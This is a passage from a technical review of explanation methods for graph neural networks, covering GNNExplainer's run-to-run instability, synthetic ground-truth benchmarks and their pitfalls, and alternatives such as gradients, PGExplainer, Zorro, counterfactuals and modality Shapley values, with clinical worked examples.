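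Integrated Gradients scored the two groups equally and still showed only one of them in 6 of the 25. Cutting the list to ten links meant breaking a tie, which the software did by the order in which the links were stored. It would break the tie the same way every time, so this arbitrary choice would get a perfect stability score. When Xu and colleagues broke such ties at random, the overlap between runs fell to 0.80, even though the explanations were no worse. Perfect stability therefore shows only that a procedure is deterministic, and other answers may be equally good. Fixing GNNExplainer's seed likewise lets an auditor reproduce the display but leaves the choice of list as arbitrary as before.

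Xu and colleagues found symmetry in 93.4% of the 4,337 molecular graphs in Mutagenicity, but it explains very little of GNNExplainer's instability. Among pairs of runs that returned different lists, only 0.4% differed by swapping symmetric parts. The remaining differences must have other causes, such as evidence that is redundant but not identical.

Exact symmetry should be even rarer among patients. Two neighbours are interchangeable only if all their features and links match. Atoms have only a few possible types, so matches are frequent, but two patients would need the same age, lab results and thousand numbers from an X-ray. For truly continuous measurements, the probability of an exact match is zero.

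But a model can create symmetry by ignoring a difference. The GCN in the molecule study didn't take bond types as input, so it couldn't distinguish some atoms that a chemist would. On average, 16.2% of the links in a MUTAG molecule belonged to a group of links that the model couldn't distinguish but a chemist could. Similarly, a clinical model that receives lab results only as normal or abnormal can't distinguish a sodium of 128 from one of 120. A small graph with a few coarse categories per node could have many exact ties.

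The remedy is to report whole groups of interchangeable links, which mathematicians call orbits:

1. Find every way of relabelling the graph that leaves it unchanged. When the prediction is about one patient, that patient must stay in place.
2. Put links that can trade places into the same group.
3. Rank the groups by their average score.
4. Add whole groups to the list until it has at least *k* links.
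5. Report how many groups there are and how large the largest one is, so that readers know they may be looking at alternatives.

On MUTAG, this removed the arbitrary choices at a cost of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule and an average of 0.43 extra links.

The method won't find two neighbours with creatinine values of 2.0 and 2.1, because the values aren't exactly equal. An analyst can test them by replacing one neighbour with the other in the explanation and checking whether the predicted risk moves by less than, say, one percentage point. This doesn't necessarily produce clean groups, because Ana may be close enough to Ben, and Ben to Carl, without Ana being close enough to Carl. For lab tests, it is simpler to define groups in advance, such as kidney tests and markers of infection.

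### A protocol for repeated runs

Ten runs per patient are a reasonable start. Nerini and colleagues normally use 30 to 100 pairs of explanations, with two new runs for each pair. They also suggest comparing every run with every other, which needs fewer runs. Ten runs then give 45 pairs, but these aren't independent because each run appears in nine of them. A confidence interval should therefore come from resampling patients, not pairs.

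The analyst should keep the model, input and explainer settings fixed and change only the seed. The analyst should then compute the overlap separately for each part of the explanation, because a joint list would mix parts with very different chance levels. The candidate count should include only items that could have received a score, which for features in PyTorch Geometric are usually the nonzero ones.

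The results for one patient might look like this:

| Part | Candidates | List length | Overlap by chance | Overlap across 10 runs | Items shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record features | 100 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 15 of 20 |
| Image features | 1,024 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2 of 20 |
| Links to neighbours | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 3 of 5 |

The record features are fairly repeatable. The links have an overlap of 0.45, only somewhat above the 0.33 that random lists would reach. The individual image features hardly repeat, but this matters less because they have no clinical names. For the X-ray, the analyst should check whether its total share of the explanation stays similar across runs and when the penalty weights change.

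Counting how often each item appears can show why the runs disagree. By chance, a record feature would appear in about two of the ten lists. Suppose creatinine appears in six and urea in the other four, so every list contains exactly one of them. This would match the two-neighbour example. To check whether the two tests are redundant, the analyst can hide each one alone and then both together. If the risk falls from 70% to 68% without creatinine, to 69% without urea and to 45% without either, they are redundant. The display should then list "kidney tests (creatinine or urea)" as one item.

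Averaging the ten masks would hide this by giving creatinine about 0.6 and urea about 0.4, as if the model relied moderately on both. Choosing the run that a doctor finds most convincing is worse, because it selects for plausibility and conceals the other nine runs.

| What the ten runs show | What to report |
|---|---|
| The lists agree well beyond chance and pass the fidelity tests | The list, with the number of runs in which each item appeared |
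| The lists differ, but each passes the fidelity tests | Groups of alternatives, and a statement that several explanations fit |
| The lists differ, and most do no better than random ones in the fidelity tests | No individual items, only results for whole modalities if those hold up |
| The lists agree but fail the fidelity tests | No list, because the explainer is repeating the same mistake |

Testing whether an explanation stays the same after retraining takes more runs. Five retrained models with five explainer seeds each give 25 explanations of the same patient, which form 50 pairs from the same model and 250 pairs from different models. If the average overlap is 0.60 within a model and 0.25 between models, the models probably use different evidence, and the analyst should label each explanation with the model version that produced it. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.28, the explainer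 is too noisy to show whether the models differ, and the analyst needs to reduce that noise before drawing conclusions about the models.

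## Testing explanations against known answers

Researchers can also test an explainer by planting a pattern in the data that determines the outcome, training a model on that data and checking whether the explainer finds the pattern. GNNExplainer became well known through tests like this. These tests measure faithfulness only if the model used the planted pattern, and a model can predict every outcome correctly by using something else in the data.

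### Houses, cycles and grids

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic datasets. In each, they attached small patterns, called motifs, to random places in a larger graph.

| Dataset | Larger graph | Planted motif | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Random graph of 300 nodes | 80 "houses" of five nodes, a square with a triangular roof | Whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
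| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs joined together | Houses | The same, plus which of the two graphs the node belongs to |
| Tree-Cycles | Binary tree with eight levels | 80 rings of six nodes | Whether a node is on a ring |
| Tree-Grid | The same tree | 80 three-by-three grids | Whether a node is on a grid |

For a node at the top of a house-shaped motif, the correct explanation is the links of that motif. Ying and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, here the chance that a link in the motif ranks above one outside it. GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid.

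When few links are correct, AUROC can be high even if the top-ranked links are wrong. Suppose a computation graph has 300 links, six of them from the house. If an explainer ranks six wrong links first and the six right ones next, its AUROC is 0.98, but none of its top six links is from the house. For nodes in the middle of a house, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's AUROC was 0.98, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the top-ranked links are correct, was 0.51.

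Ying and colleagues also set the length of each explanation to the size of the true motif, which nobody knows for a real patient. The length greatly affects how many of the right links an explanation includes. For nodes at the top of a house-shaped motif, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the six highest-ranked links included 65% of the right ones on average, and the 20 highest-ranked included 98%.

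### When the model uses something else

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber and colleagues objected to testing explanations against known answers at all. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises several of their reasons. The most basic is that the model may not rely on the planted motif.

Tree-Cycles is a good example. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a GNN built from decision trees, so a person can read its rules. On this dataset, the model found nodes with exactly two links and then checked whether a node had such neighbours. Most internal nodes of a binary tree have three links and the leaves have one, so this shortcut works well without checking that the ring closes. A faithful explanation would show a few nearby nodes, and it would lose marks on the benchmark for leaving out the far side of the ring.

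The houses have the same problem. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that a trained model usually classified a node in the middle of the house correctly from the square alone or the roof alone, with about as little uncertainty as from the whole house. They propose testing several candidate patterns on the trained model and taking the one with the lowest entropy as the right answer. This bases the answer on the model, but GNNExplainer's original objective also rewards low entropy, so the test would favour methods of that type.

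Sometimes a model makes a prediction because a feature is absent, so no part of the input explains it. In another *DT+GNN* experiment, each graph contained either a house or a cycle. The model learned to recognise houses and classified every other graph as a cycle, so an explanation that highlighted the cycle would be wrong, even though the cycle had been deliberately included. Ordinary networks can do the same through bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input. A clinical model could similarly predict survival because it found no sign of danger, and GNNExplainer would still score whatever was in the record.

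If either of two motifs is enough to decide the outcome but the benchmark accepts only one, an explainer that correctly reports the other scores zero. The test also means little if the model is weak. A model that is right 60% of the time on a two-class task has probably not learned the planted rule, so an explainer that finds the motif is describing the data rather than the model.

A benchmark can also be too easy. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that personalized PageRank did best on the standard synthetic datasets. PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk from the explained node reaches them, without running the model. It can do well because the motif is usually next to the explained node. A method that doesn't use the model can't explain it, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence of faithfulness.

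### How later benchmarks respond

Faber and colleagues released three replacement tests, including one for negative evidence (evidence against the predicted class). Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built ShapeGGen, which generates new datasets with known answers. In these datasets, a node's class depends on how many motifs lie within one link of it. ShapeGGen records separate correct answers for nodes, links and features, and the benchmark includes random explanations as a control.

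To deal with redundancy, they compare each explanation with every acceptable answer and keep the best match. With $\zeta$ for the set of acceptable answers and $M^p$ for the explanation, the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{GEA}=\max_{M^g\in\zeta}\ \mathrm{Jaccard}(M^g, M^p)$$

Scoring an explanation by its overlap with the closest acceptable answer works when the model uses only one of those answers. Suppose two motifs of three links each are both acceptable and the model uses both. A faithful explanation lists all six links, but its overlap with either motif is 3/6, so it scores 0.5. An explanation that lists only one motif scores 1, even though it leaves out half of the evidence.

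For molecules, the Mutagenicity data were cut from 4,337 graphs to the 1,768 whose labels match the presence or absence of chemical groups known to cause mutations. This removes cases where the accepted answer is plainly wrong, but a model can still rely on other features that often occur with those groups.

GNNExplainer scored close to chance in two comparisons. On the main ShapeGGen dataset, its accuracy for nodes was 0.102, below the 0.148 for random explanations. SubgraphX, which searches for important subgraphs, scored 0.324. In the other comparison, GNNExplainer scored 0.103 and random explanations scored 0.075.

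Its explanations on the main dataset nevertheless preserved the model's output slightly better than random ones did, with an unfaithfulness of 0.534 against 0.579 (lower is better). The mismatch may have arisen because the model wasn't relying only on the motifs. ShapeGGen also gives each node four features that depend on its class, so a model can predict the class to some extent without counting motifs.

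Planting a known fault in the model answers Faber and colleagues more directly. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which each graph is a motif attached to a base graph. In the clean version, the type of base graph is unrelated to the motif. In the biased version, certain motifs tend to come with certain base graphs, so the model can learn to use the base graph as a shortcut. The researchers tuned each explainer on the model trained on clean data, then applied it to the model trained on biased data. A good explanation of the biased model should highlight the base graph, even though the motif determines the correct label.

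This is closer to what a hospital needs. If portable X-ray machines are used mostly for very sick patients, a model may learn to recognise the machine, and an explainer that highlights the lungs anyway will hide the fault. On MixMotif, PGExplainer still gave misleading explanations, but the researchers' modified version did better.

*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) points out that synthetic datasets often lack real-world complexity, while real datasets with known explanations are hard or impossible to create.

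### Planted signals in gene networks

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) planted signals that resemble ways genes act together. Each node is a gene with one number for its activity, and the model predicts whether the signal is up or down.

- In the "needle" task, one gene out of 8 decides the outcome.
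- In the "hub" task, a central gene changes moderately and its direct neighbours change more. The graph has 10 genes.
- In the "pathway" task, five connected genes out of 12 change together.
- In the "cascade" task, five genes out of 12 form a chain along which the signal grows.

They made 300 graphs for each task and trained a three-layer GNN that was 100% accurate on the test graphs, which addresses the weak-model objection. They then ran four explainers, including Integrated Gradients, on 20 test graphs per task. The table gives the hit rate, which is the share of graphs in which the top-scoring gene was a true signal gene, and the average share of the total score that went to true signal genes.

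| Task | Hit rate, GNNExplainer | Hit rate, Integrated Gradients | Share on true genes, GNNExplainer | Share on true genes, Integrated Gradients | Share if all genes score equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.167 | 0.649 | 0.125 |
| Hub | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.676 | 0.930 | Depends on the number of neighbours |
| Pathway | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.495 | 0.727 | 0.417 |
| Cascade | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.482 | 0.776 | 0.417 |

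Of the other two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, was close to Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients were close to GNNExplainer on the pathway and cascade tasks.

GNNExplainer nearly always ranked a true gene first, but the share of its total score that went to true genes was only slightly higher than if all genes had scored equally. Higgins and colleagues also report that its top five included at least one true gene every time. This is weak evidence of accuracy on pathways and cascades, because five genes picked at random from 12 would include at least one of the five true genes 97% of the time.

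### Small sufficient sets and distributed mechanisms

Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does worse because it looks for a compact set that preserves the prediction, which can leave out much of the mechanism. The reasoning is sound. Suppose each of the five pathway genes adds 2 to the model's logit (log-odds). One gene alone gives a probability of 88%, two give 98% and three give 99.8%. Adding the second gene lowers the prediction loss by 0.11, but adding the third lowers it by only 0.016. With 12 genes and PyTorch Geometric's default settings, each gene kept adds a size penalty of 1/12, or 0.083, so the best mask keeps two pathway genes and drops the other three, even though all five contribute equally to the logit.

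However, this can't be the main reason for the low scores in the table. A mask that kept only two true genes would put all of its score on true genes and get 1.0. A share of 0.495 means about half of the score went to genes that carried only noise.

The narrow range of the scores is a more likely cause. Higgins and colleagues ran PyTorch Geometric's explainer for 100 steps, which at the default step size leaves most scores between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if every true gene ended at 0.73 and every other gene at 0.27, the share on true genes would be about 0.66 for a pathway and 0.28 for a needle. Integrated Gradients has no such limit, because it can give an irrelevant gene a score close to 0.

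A fairer comparison would count how many of the five true genes appear in each method's top five. That count does not depend on the spread of the scores, and it would also show when an explanation included only two genes.

### Known cancer genes

Higgins and colleagues then trained the same kind of model to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue, using gene activity in 1,222 samples and a protein interaction network. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. The data had no planted signal, so they used four well-known cancer genes and all their direct neighbours in the network as the expected answer. Enrichment is the average score inside such a neighbourhood divided by the average outside it.

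| Gene | Genes in its neighbourhood | Enrichment, GNNExplainer | Enrichment, Integrated Gradients | AUROC, GNNExplainer | AUROC, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRCA1 | 775 | 0.13 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| ESR1 | 873 | 0.27 | 10.7 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| MYC | 2,024 | 0.20 | 11.2 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| TP53 | 2,056 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

GNNExplainer failed badly on enrichment, since genes near the known cancer genes scored lower than the rest. Integrated Gradients did even worse than GNNExplainer on AUROC, which uses only the order of the genes. The two results are consistent if Integrated Gradients gave a few of the nearby genes very high scores and most of them very low ones.

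GNNExplainer's failure is partly due to how many links each gene has. Higgins and colleagues ranked every gene by the average score of the genes one or two links away, relative to those further away. In GNNExplainer's ranking, TP53 was at the 22nd percentile. After they removed the effect of the number of links, TP53 rose to the 83rd percentile. The other three genes rose by 41 to 55 percentile points.

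Integrated Gradients also gave all four genes a score of exactly 0 and gave their neighbours high scores, which Higgins and colleagues interpret as a signature of disease hubs. Alternatively, the input may have recorded these genes' activity as 0, for example because their names didn't match between the two data sources. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline always gives such a gene a score of 0. Plain gradients can be nonzero even when the input is 0, and they gave ESR1 and TP53 clearly nonzero scores. Checking the input values for the four genes would show whether this is the cause.

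Even with perfect data, an explanation that missed the known cancer genes could still be faithful, because it describes the model and the list of expected genes comes from research on the disease. Tumours differ from normal tissue in the activity of many genes, so a classifier can do well without these four. TP53 often contributes to cancer through mutations, which may barely change the gene's activity. If the model ignored TP53, a faithful explanation would leave it out, and one that included it would be plausible but wrong. For the same reason, the high enrichment of Integrated Gradients doesn't prove that it is faithful. A fidelity test on each neighbourhood would be better evidence of either method's faithfulness.

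### Pathologists' concepts

*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* uses expert knowledge as the standard more systematically. Three pathologists labelled 4,391 images of breast tissue from 325 slides as benign, atypical or malignant. Each image was turned into a graph, averaging 1,468 cell nuclei, and the GNN's F1 score, an average of precision and recall, was 74.2%.

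The researchers took the 5 to 50 highest-scoring nuclei in each image and measured five concepts that pathologists use: size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromaticity, which covers texture. For each pair of classes, they computed the distance between the distributions of these measurements. If the important nuclei in malignant images are much larger than those in benign images, the explainer scores well on size.

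Separately, three pathologists ranked how useful each concept is for telling each pair of classes apart. The correlation between these ranks and the measured separations shows whether the explainer emphasises the same concepts as the experts. The table gives the sum of the correlations for the three pairs of classes, so the highest possible agreement is 3.

| Explainer | Separation, best concept | Separation, average concept | Agreement with pathologists |
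|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 12.98 | 6.25 | 0.72 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 9.09 | 5.85 | 1.16 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 9.01 | 5.80 | 1.14 |
| GraphLRP | 6.07 | 4.44 | −0.87 |
| Random nuclei | 3.39 | 3.00 | −0.86 |

GNNExplainer separated the classes best, mostly through the size of the nuclei, while the two gradient-based Grad-CAM methods agreed more with the pathologists. The agreement scores are unreliable because each correlation has only five points, one per concept. For benign against malignant, GNNExplainer's correlation was 0.36 and GraphGrad-CAM++'s was 0.58, both below the roughly 0.88 needed for statistical significance with five points.

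The separation scores are well above chance, but they don't show that the model used the size of the nuclei. An explainer could get an excellent score using only the model's prediction, by picking the largest nuclei when it was "malignant" and the smallest when it was "benign". The study is more useful for describing explanations in terms that pathologists understand. A pathologist can check under a microscope whether the important nuclei are unusually large, and an analyst can then change the size of the nuclei to test whether it affects the model's prediction.

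### A planted test for records and X-rays

For a model with two modalities, a planted test should show whether the explainer attributes predictions to the right one. A researcher can build such a test by keeping real records and X-rays but replacing the real outcome with an artificial one. The researcher adds a signal $R$ to each record, such as a particular pattern of lab results, and a signal $I$ to each X-ray, such as a faint mark. Each signal is set at random to 1 or −1, so nothing else in the data can predict the outcome.

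The test has four versions. For each, the table shows the log-odds that an ideal model would learn and the risk it predicts when the analyst replaces a signal with 0 for a patient who has the outcome.

| Where the signal is | Log-odds | Full input | Records hidden | X-ray hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | $4R$ | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| X-rays only | $4I$ | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
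| Both, redundantly ($R=I$) | $2R+2I$ | 98% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Interaction ($R\neq I$) | $-4RI$ | 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the interaction version, a patient has the outcome only if the two signals differ, so neither signal alone predicts the outcome, and a correct explanation has to include both. In the redundant version, either signal is an acceptable answer, and an explainer may return a different one on each run.

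A real model may not learn these formulas, so the researcher has to check what it learned before testing any explainer. In the records-only version, flipping $R$ should reverse the prediction, and swapping the X-ray with another patient's should change almost nothing. In the redundant version, the model might learn $4R$ and ignore the X-ray. Testing it on patients whose signals conflict would reveal this. With $R=1$ and $I=-1$, a model that uses both signals equally gives a risk of 50%, while one that uses only the records gives 98%. The right answer for the explainer then comes from the model's behaviour rather than the design of the data, which meets the main objection of Faber and colleagues.

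Each planted signal should cover the same number of features, say five in each modality. The researcher can then count how many planted features appear in the explainer's top 20, and compare that count with the counts from random lists and across several seeds. ShapeGGen's separate answers for features and links suggest also planting a signal in a neighbour's record, so that the explainer has to find both the neighbour and the feature.

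Passing such a test wouldn't guarantee good explanations of real outcomes. Chaszczewicz notes that results on data with known answers don't necessarily carry over to the dataset of interest, and real signals are weaker and harder to separate than planted ones. Failing would be more informative. The readmission masks had 88 to 93 image features in each top 100. If the same explainer also put about 90 image features in the top 100 for a model known to use only the records, the readmission counts would not be evidence that the readmission model relied on X-rays.

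## Other methods and what each repairs

The right replacement for GNNExplainer depends on which test it fails. A method that gives the same scores on every run can still highlight evidence that the prediction doesn't need, and a faster method can be just as noisy.

### Scores that change between runs

Gradient methods have no random starting values, so repeated runs on the same model and patient give the same scores. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Input × Gradient multiplies that rate by the input's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight path from a baseline $z$ to the patient's actual values $x$:

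$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-z_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(z+t(x-z)\big)\,dt$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(z)$, the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

Ana's risk of 77% depends on her own creatinine of 1.0 and Ben's of 2.0, and the model gives both the same weight.

| Method | Ana's creatinine | Ben's creatinine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
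| Plain gradient | 0.36 | 0.36 | No clear meaning |
| Input × Gradient | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of 2.33 | −0.18 | −0.04 | −0.22 |

The Input × Gradient scores add up to more than the whole risk, so they can't be shares of it. The Integrated Gradients scores can be, but their signs depend on the baseline. Both values raise the risk compared with zero but lower it compared with the three patients' average of 2.33. The average is probably more useful to a doctor, since no patient has a creatinine of zero.

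The same calculation works for links if the analyst treats a link's strength as an input. Raising the strength of Ana's link from 0 to 1 lifts her risk from 6% to 77%, so the link scores 0.71. Unlike a mask score, this score has a sign. Input × Gradient needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Integrated Gradients with 50 points on the path needs 50 of each, half as many as GNNExplainer's default.

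Gradient scores are better for ranking than for masking. In a synthetic test in *Zorro*, 89% of the top five nodes by Input × Gradient belonged to the planted motif, compared with 40% for GNNExplainer. When used as soft masks on real citation networks, gradient scores preserved the predicted class about as often as an empty explanation did, probably because raw gradients are so small that masking with them hides nearly everything. The ranking result is also doubtful, because Input × Gradient had already reached 88% after one round of training, when the model had learned very little.

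Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) also conclude in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that feature attributions can't capture the nonlinear effects of edge features. Using a deterministic explainer removes only the noise from the explainer itself, so the differences between retrained models that Sahoo and Mishra measured remain.

An analyst who wants to keep GNNExplainer can average the masks from several runs. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) describes any single run as unreliable because results vary so much between runs. Averaging ten runs takes ten times as long and reduces the noise from the starting values to about a third, but the average still doesn't show that features such as creatinine and urea can be alternatives to each other.

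Consensus ranking combines different explainers instead of repeated runs. Higgins and colleagues merged the rankings from four methods and added a score for genes whose close neighbours rank highly. The combined ranking placed all four of their well-known cancer genes near the top. However, they designed the neighbour score after seeing that pattern around the same four genes, so this result is weak evidence that the score would find other cancer genes.

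Agreement between explainers can also come from a shared flaw. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer would all rate an absent diagnosis recorded as 0 as unimportant if the baseline were zero.

### Slow fitting for each patient

PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network that can then score the links of any patient without a new optimisation. For a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ and an explained patient $v$, the network computes

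$$\omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\,z_j;\,z_v]\big)$$

where each $z$ is the embedding that the trained GNN has already computed for that node. During training, PGExplainer turns each $\omega$ into a random link strength,

$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A small $\tau$ pushes most strengths close to 0 or 1, so the GNN sees something closer to a hard mask while the explainer is still learning.

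The paper's loss also differs from GNNExplainer's by comparing the masked output with the model's original probabilities, not only with the predicted class. This matters for clinical risks because if the model predicts a 40% risk of death for a patient, the prediction part of the loss is lowest when the masked graph also gives 40%.

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer produces explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, but that comparison leaves out PGExplainer's training time. *Zorro* reports 0.05 seconds per explanation with PGExplainer and 0.30 with GNNExplainer. At those speeds, if training took ten minutes, a hospital would have to explain predictions for 2,400 patients before it saved any time.

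PGExplainer handles one kind of redundancy well. If the GNN gives two neighbours the same embedding, PGExplainer gives their links to the patient the same score, whereas GNNExplainer might score either link higher.

PGExplainer produces no feature mask, so it can't show which lab results influenced a prediction. It also moves the randomness into training, and *LogicXGNN* (2025) describes explanation quality as highly sensitive to settings and seeds. Luo and colleagues found PGExplainer more accurate than GNNExplainer on all six of their datasets. In the *Zorro* test on a version of one of those datasets, however, the precision of PGExplainer's top five nodes was 0.19, compared with 0.40 for GNNExplainer. The two studies use different measures, but a gap this large is a good reason to train PGExplainer with several seeds before relying on it.

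### Soft masks that fail after the cut

*Zorro* avoids the cut from a soft mask to a short list by searching for a hard list directly. It judges a candidate list by keeping the listed values, filling in everything else with random values from the dataset and checking whether the predicted class survives. With $M$ for the hard mask and $Z$ for the random values, the score is

$$\mathcal F(M)=\mathbb E_Z\Big[\mathbb 1\big\{\Phi\big(X\odot M+Z\odot(1-M)\big)=\Phi(X)\big\}\Big]$$

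The search is greedy:

1. Select the single node or feature that best preserves the class.
2. Try adding each of the ten most promising nodes and ten most promising features.
3. Keep the addition with the highest score.
4. Repeat until the score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.85.

When the researchers replaced every feature with zero, the models still predicted the original class for between 8% and 50% of nodes, depending on the model and dataset. An explanation that selects no features can therefore pass a sufficiency test that uses zeros. Filling with random values protects against this. Under random filling, GNNExplainer's masks scored between 0.51 and 0.73.

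With 100 random fillings per candidate, each step takes about 2,000 model runs. An explanation took 7 seconds at a threshold of 0.85 and 15 seconds at 0.98. That is slow for a benchmark but acceptable for a single patient. The random fillings also make the scores noisy. A true score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so candidates with close scores can change rank between runs.

The method has two faults that matter more in medicine. It draws each feature separately, so it can create the same unrealistic combinations of lab results as GNNExplainer's sampled baseline. It also preserves the predicted class rather than the risk, although an analyst could change the test to require the risk to stay within, say, five percentage points of the original.

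Greedy search can miss evidence that works only in combination. For example, if two planted signals predict the outcome only when they differ, neither improves the score alone. SeeExplainer, from Chen and colleagues, partly addresses this by removing whole clusters of links around well-connected nodes. But the clusters depend only on the shape of the graph, so the method can still miss combinations of links in different clusters and any combination of a lab result and an X-ray.

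Verma and colleagues also search for a hard subgraph, but they favour one that resembles the explanations of slightly altered copies of the graph. This suits a patient graph that changes daily. With ten altered copies, the first stage of the search has to run 11 times.

### Evidence that is sufficient but not necessary

Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change that gives a different prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) writes the problem as

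$$G^*=\arg\min_{G'}\ \Delta(G,G')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(G')\neq\Phi(G)$$

where $\Delta$ measures the distance between the original graph and the changed one. For Ana, the answer is to remove the link to Ben. For Ben, it is to remove both links, which lowers his value to 1.0. The counterfactual therefore names both links, which GNNExplainer's nearly equal scores couldn't establish. Carl stays flagged without any links, so no counterfactual exists unless the method can also change his creatinine.

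CF-GNNExplainer is the best-known method of this kind. It uses gradients to learn a matrix that removes links, running a separate optimisation for each case (*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, 2022). In *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021), Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues found counterfactuals for most cases in three datasets while removing fewer than three links on average.

Success rates for such searches vary greatly. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) found that CF-GNNExplainer changed every prediction on three node datasets but only 39% on Tree-Cycles. Among methods for whole graphs, CF², which only removes links, succeeded for 1% of graphs made from Twitter posts. D4Explainer, which can also add links, succeeded for 82% but took 13 hours to train on that dataset. In *MPGE* (2026), 32% of counterfactual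 searches on one set of molecules failed, as did 36% on another, mostly because eight edits weren't enough.

*ATEX-CF* (2026) also allows new links, which yields more counterfactuals, but they are harder to use in a patient graph. "The model would predict readmission if this patient were linked to that one" describes the similarity rule more than the patient. A counterfactual that changes an abnormal lab result to a normal one is easier to interpret.

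Small neighbourhoods don't need a specialised method. For a patient with ten neighbours, trying every set of up to three links takes 175 model runs and is certain to find the smallest set that flips the predicted class, if one that small exists. The size of that set needs careful interpretation because it depends on how close the patient is to the threshold. At a predicted risk of 51%, a trivial change may flip the class, while at 98% the search may find nothing. Searching for a fixed fall in risk, such as ten percentage points, makes patients easier to compare.

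### The contribution of a whole modality

Shapley values over modalities need only four model outputs when there are two modalities. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.27 with neither input, 0.70 with only the records, 0.45 with only the images and 0.72 with both. Each modality's value is its average effect over the two orders in which the inputs could arrive:

$$\phi_{\text{records}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.70-0.27)+(0.72-0.45)\big]=0.35$$

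$$\phi_{\text{images}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.45-0.27)+(0.72-0.70)\big]=0.10$$

The two values add up to 0.45, the full rise from 0.27 to 0.72. The images' value of 0.10 is an average, because they raise the risk by 0.18 on their own but by only 0.02 when the model already has the records. The interaction, 0.72 − 0.70 − 0.45 + 0.27, is −0.16, which indicates that the two inputs largely overlap. A display that gives only 0.35 and 0.10 would not show this overlap.

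The replacement for an absent modality can change the result. Suppose the figures above came from substituting other patients' data. The model might treat a blank X-ray as a clear chest instead, which would lower both outputs that lack the real image:

| Replacement for the X-ray | Neither | Records only | Images only | Both | Value of records | Value of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients' X-rays | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
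| Blank X-ray | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The images' value doubles, although the model, the patient and the real X-ray are the same.

Kamalov (2026) found a similar effect in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. The model used six data modalities to predict whether mild cognitive impairment would become Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid up to four of them for each of 307 patients, filled the gaps with averages and computed exact Shapley values. The missing modalities received 17.8% of the credit when the reference was a sample of real patients, but none when it was also the average, because the filled-in values and the reference were then identical.

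Kamalov calls this "phantom attribution" and treats it as unfaithful. The scores may describe the computation correctly, since the model responds to filled-in values, but they would mislead a doctor. One remedy is to keep the filled-in value fixed in every run and divide the credit only among the modalities for which the patient has data.

Published "Shapley values" for modalities also measure different quantities. *Lluna* (2026) measures how much each modality helps a fixed model predict the true answer, so a modality that makes predictions worse can have a negative value. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) trains a separate model for each subset of modalities, so its values measure the information in the data rather than one model's reliance on it. Neither method explains why a model predicted a 72% risk for a particular patient.

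Another approach computes a value for every feature and then compares the modalities. *Explainable Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Imaging and Clinical Data* (2026) does this for mouth images and a questionnaire, and *CureGraph* (2025) does it for embeddings of text, images and reviews. The comparison depends on how each modality's values are added up. If 1,024 image features have values that alternate between 0.001 and −0.001, their sum is zero but the sum of their absolute values is 1.02. Treating the whole X-ray as one feature avoids this problem.

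The number of combinations doubles with each modality, from 4 with two modalities to 64 with Kamalov's six. The links can also count as an item, so records, images and neighbours give eight combinations. Replacing hidden inputs with data from 100 real patients multiplies the runs by up to 100, which is still feasible for a few modalities.

### Masks added after training

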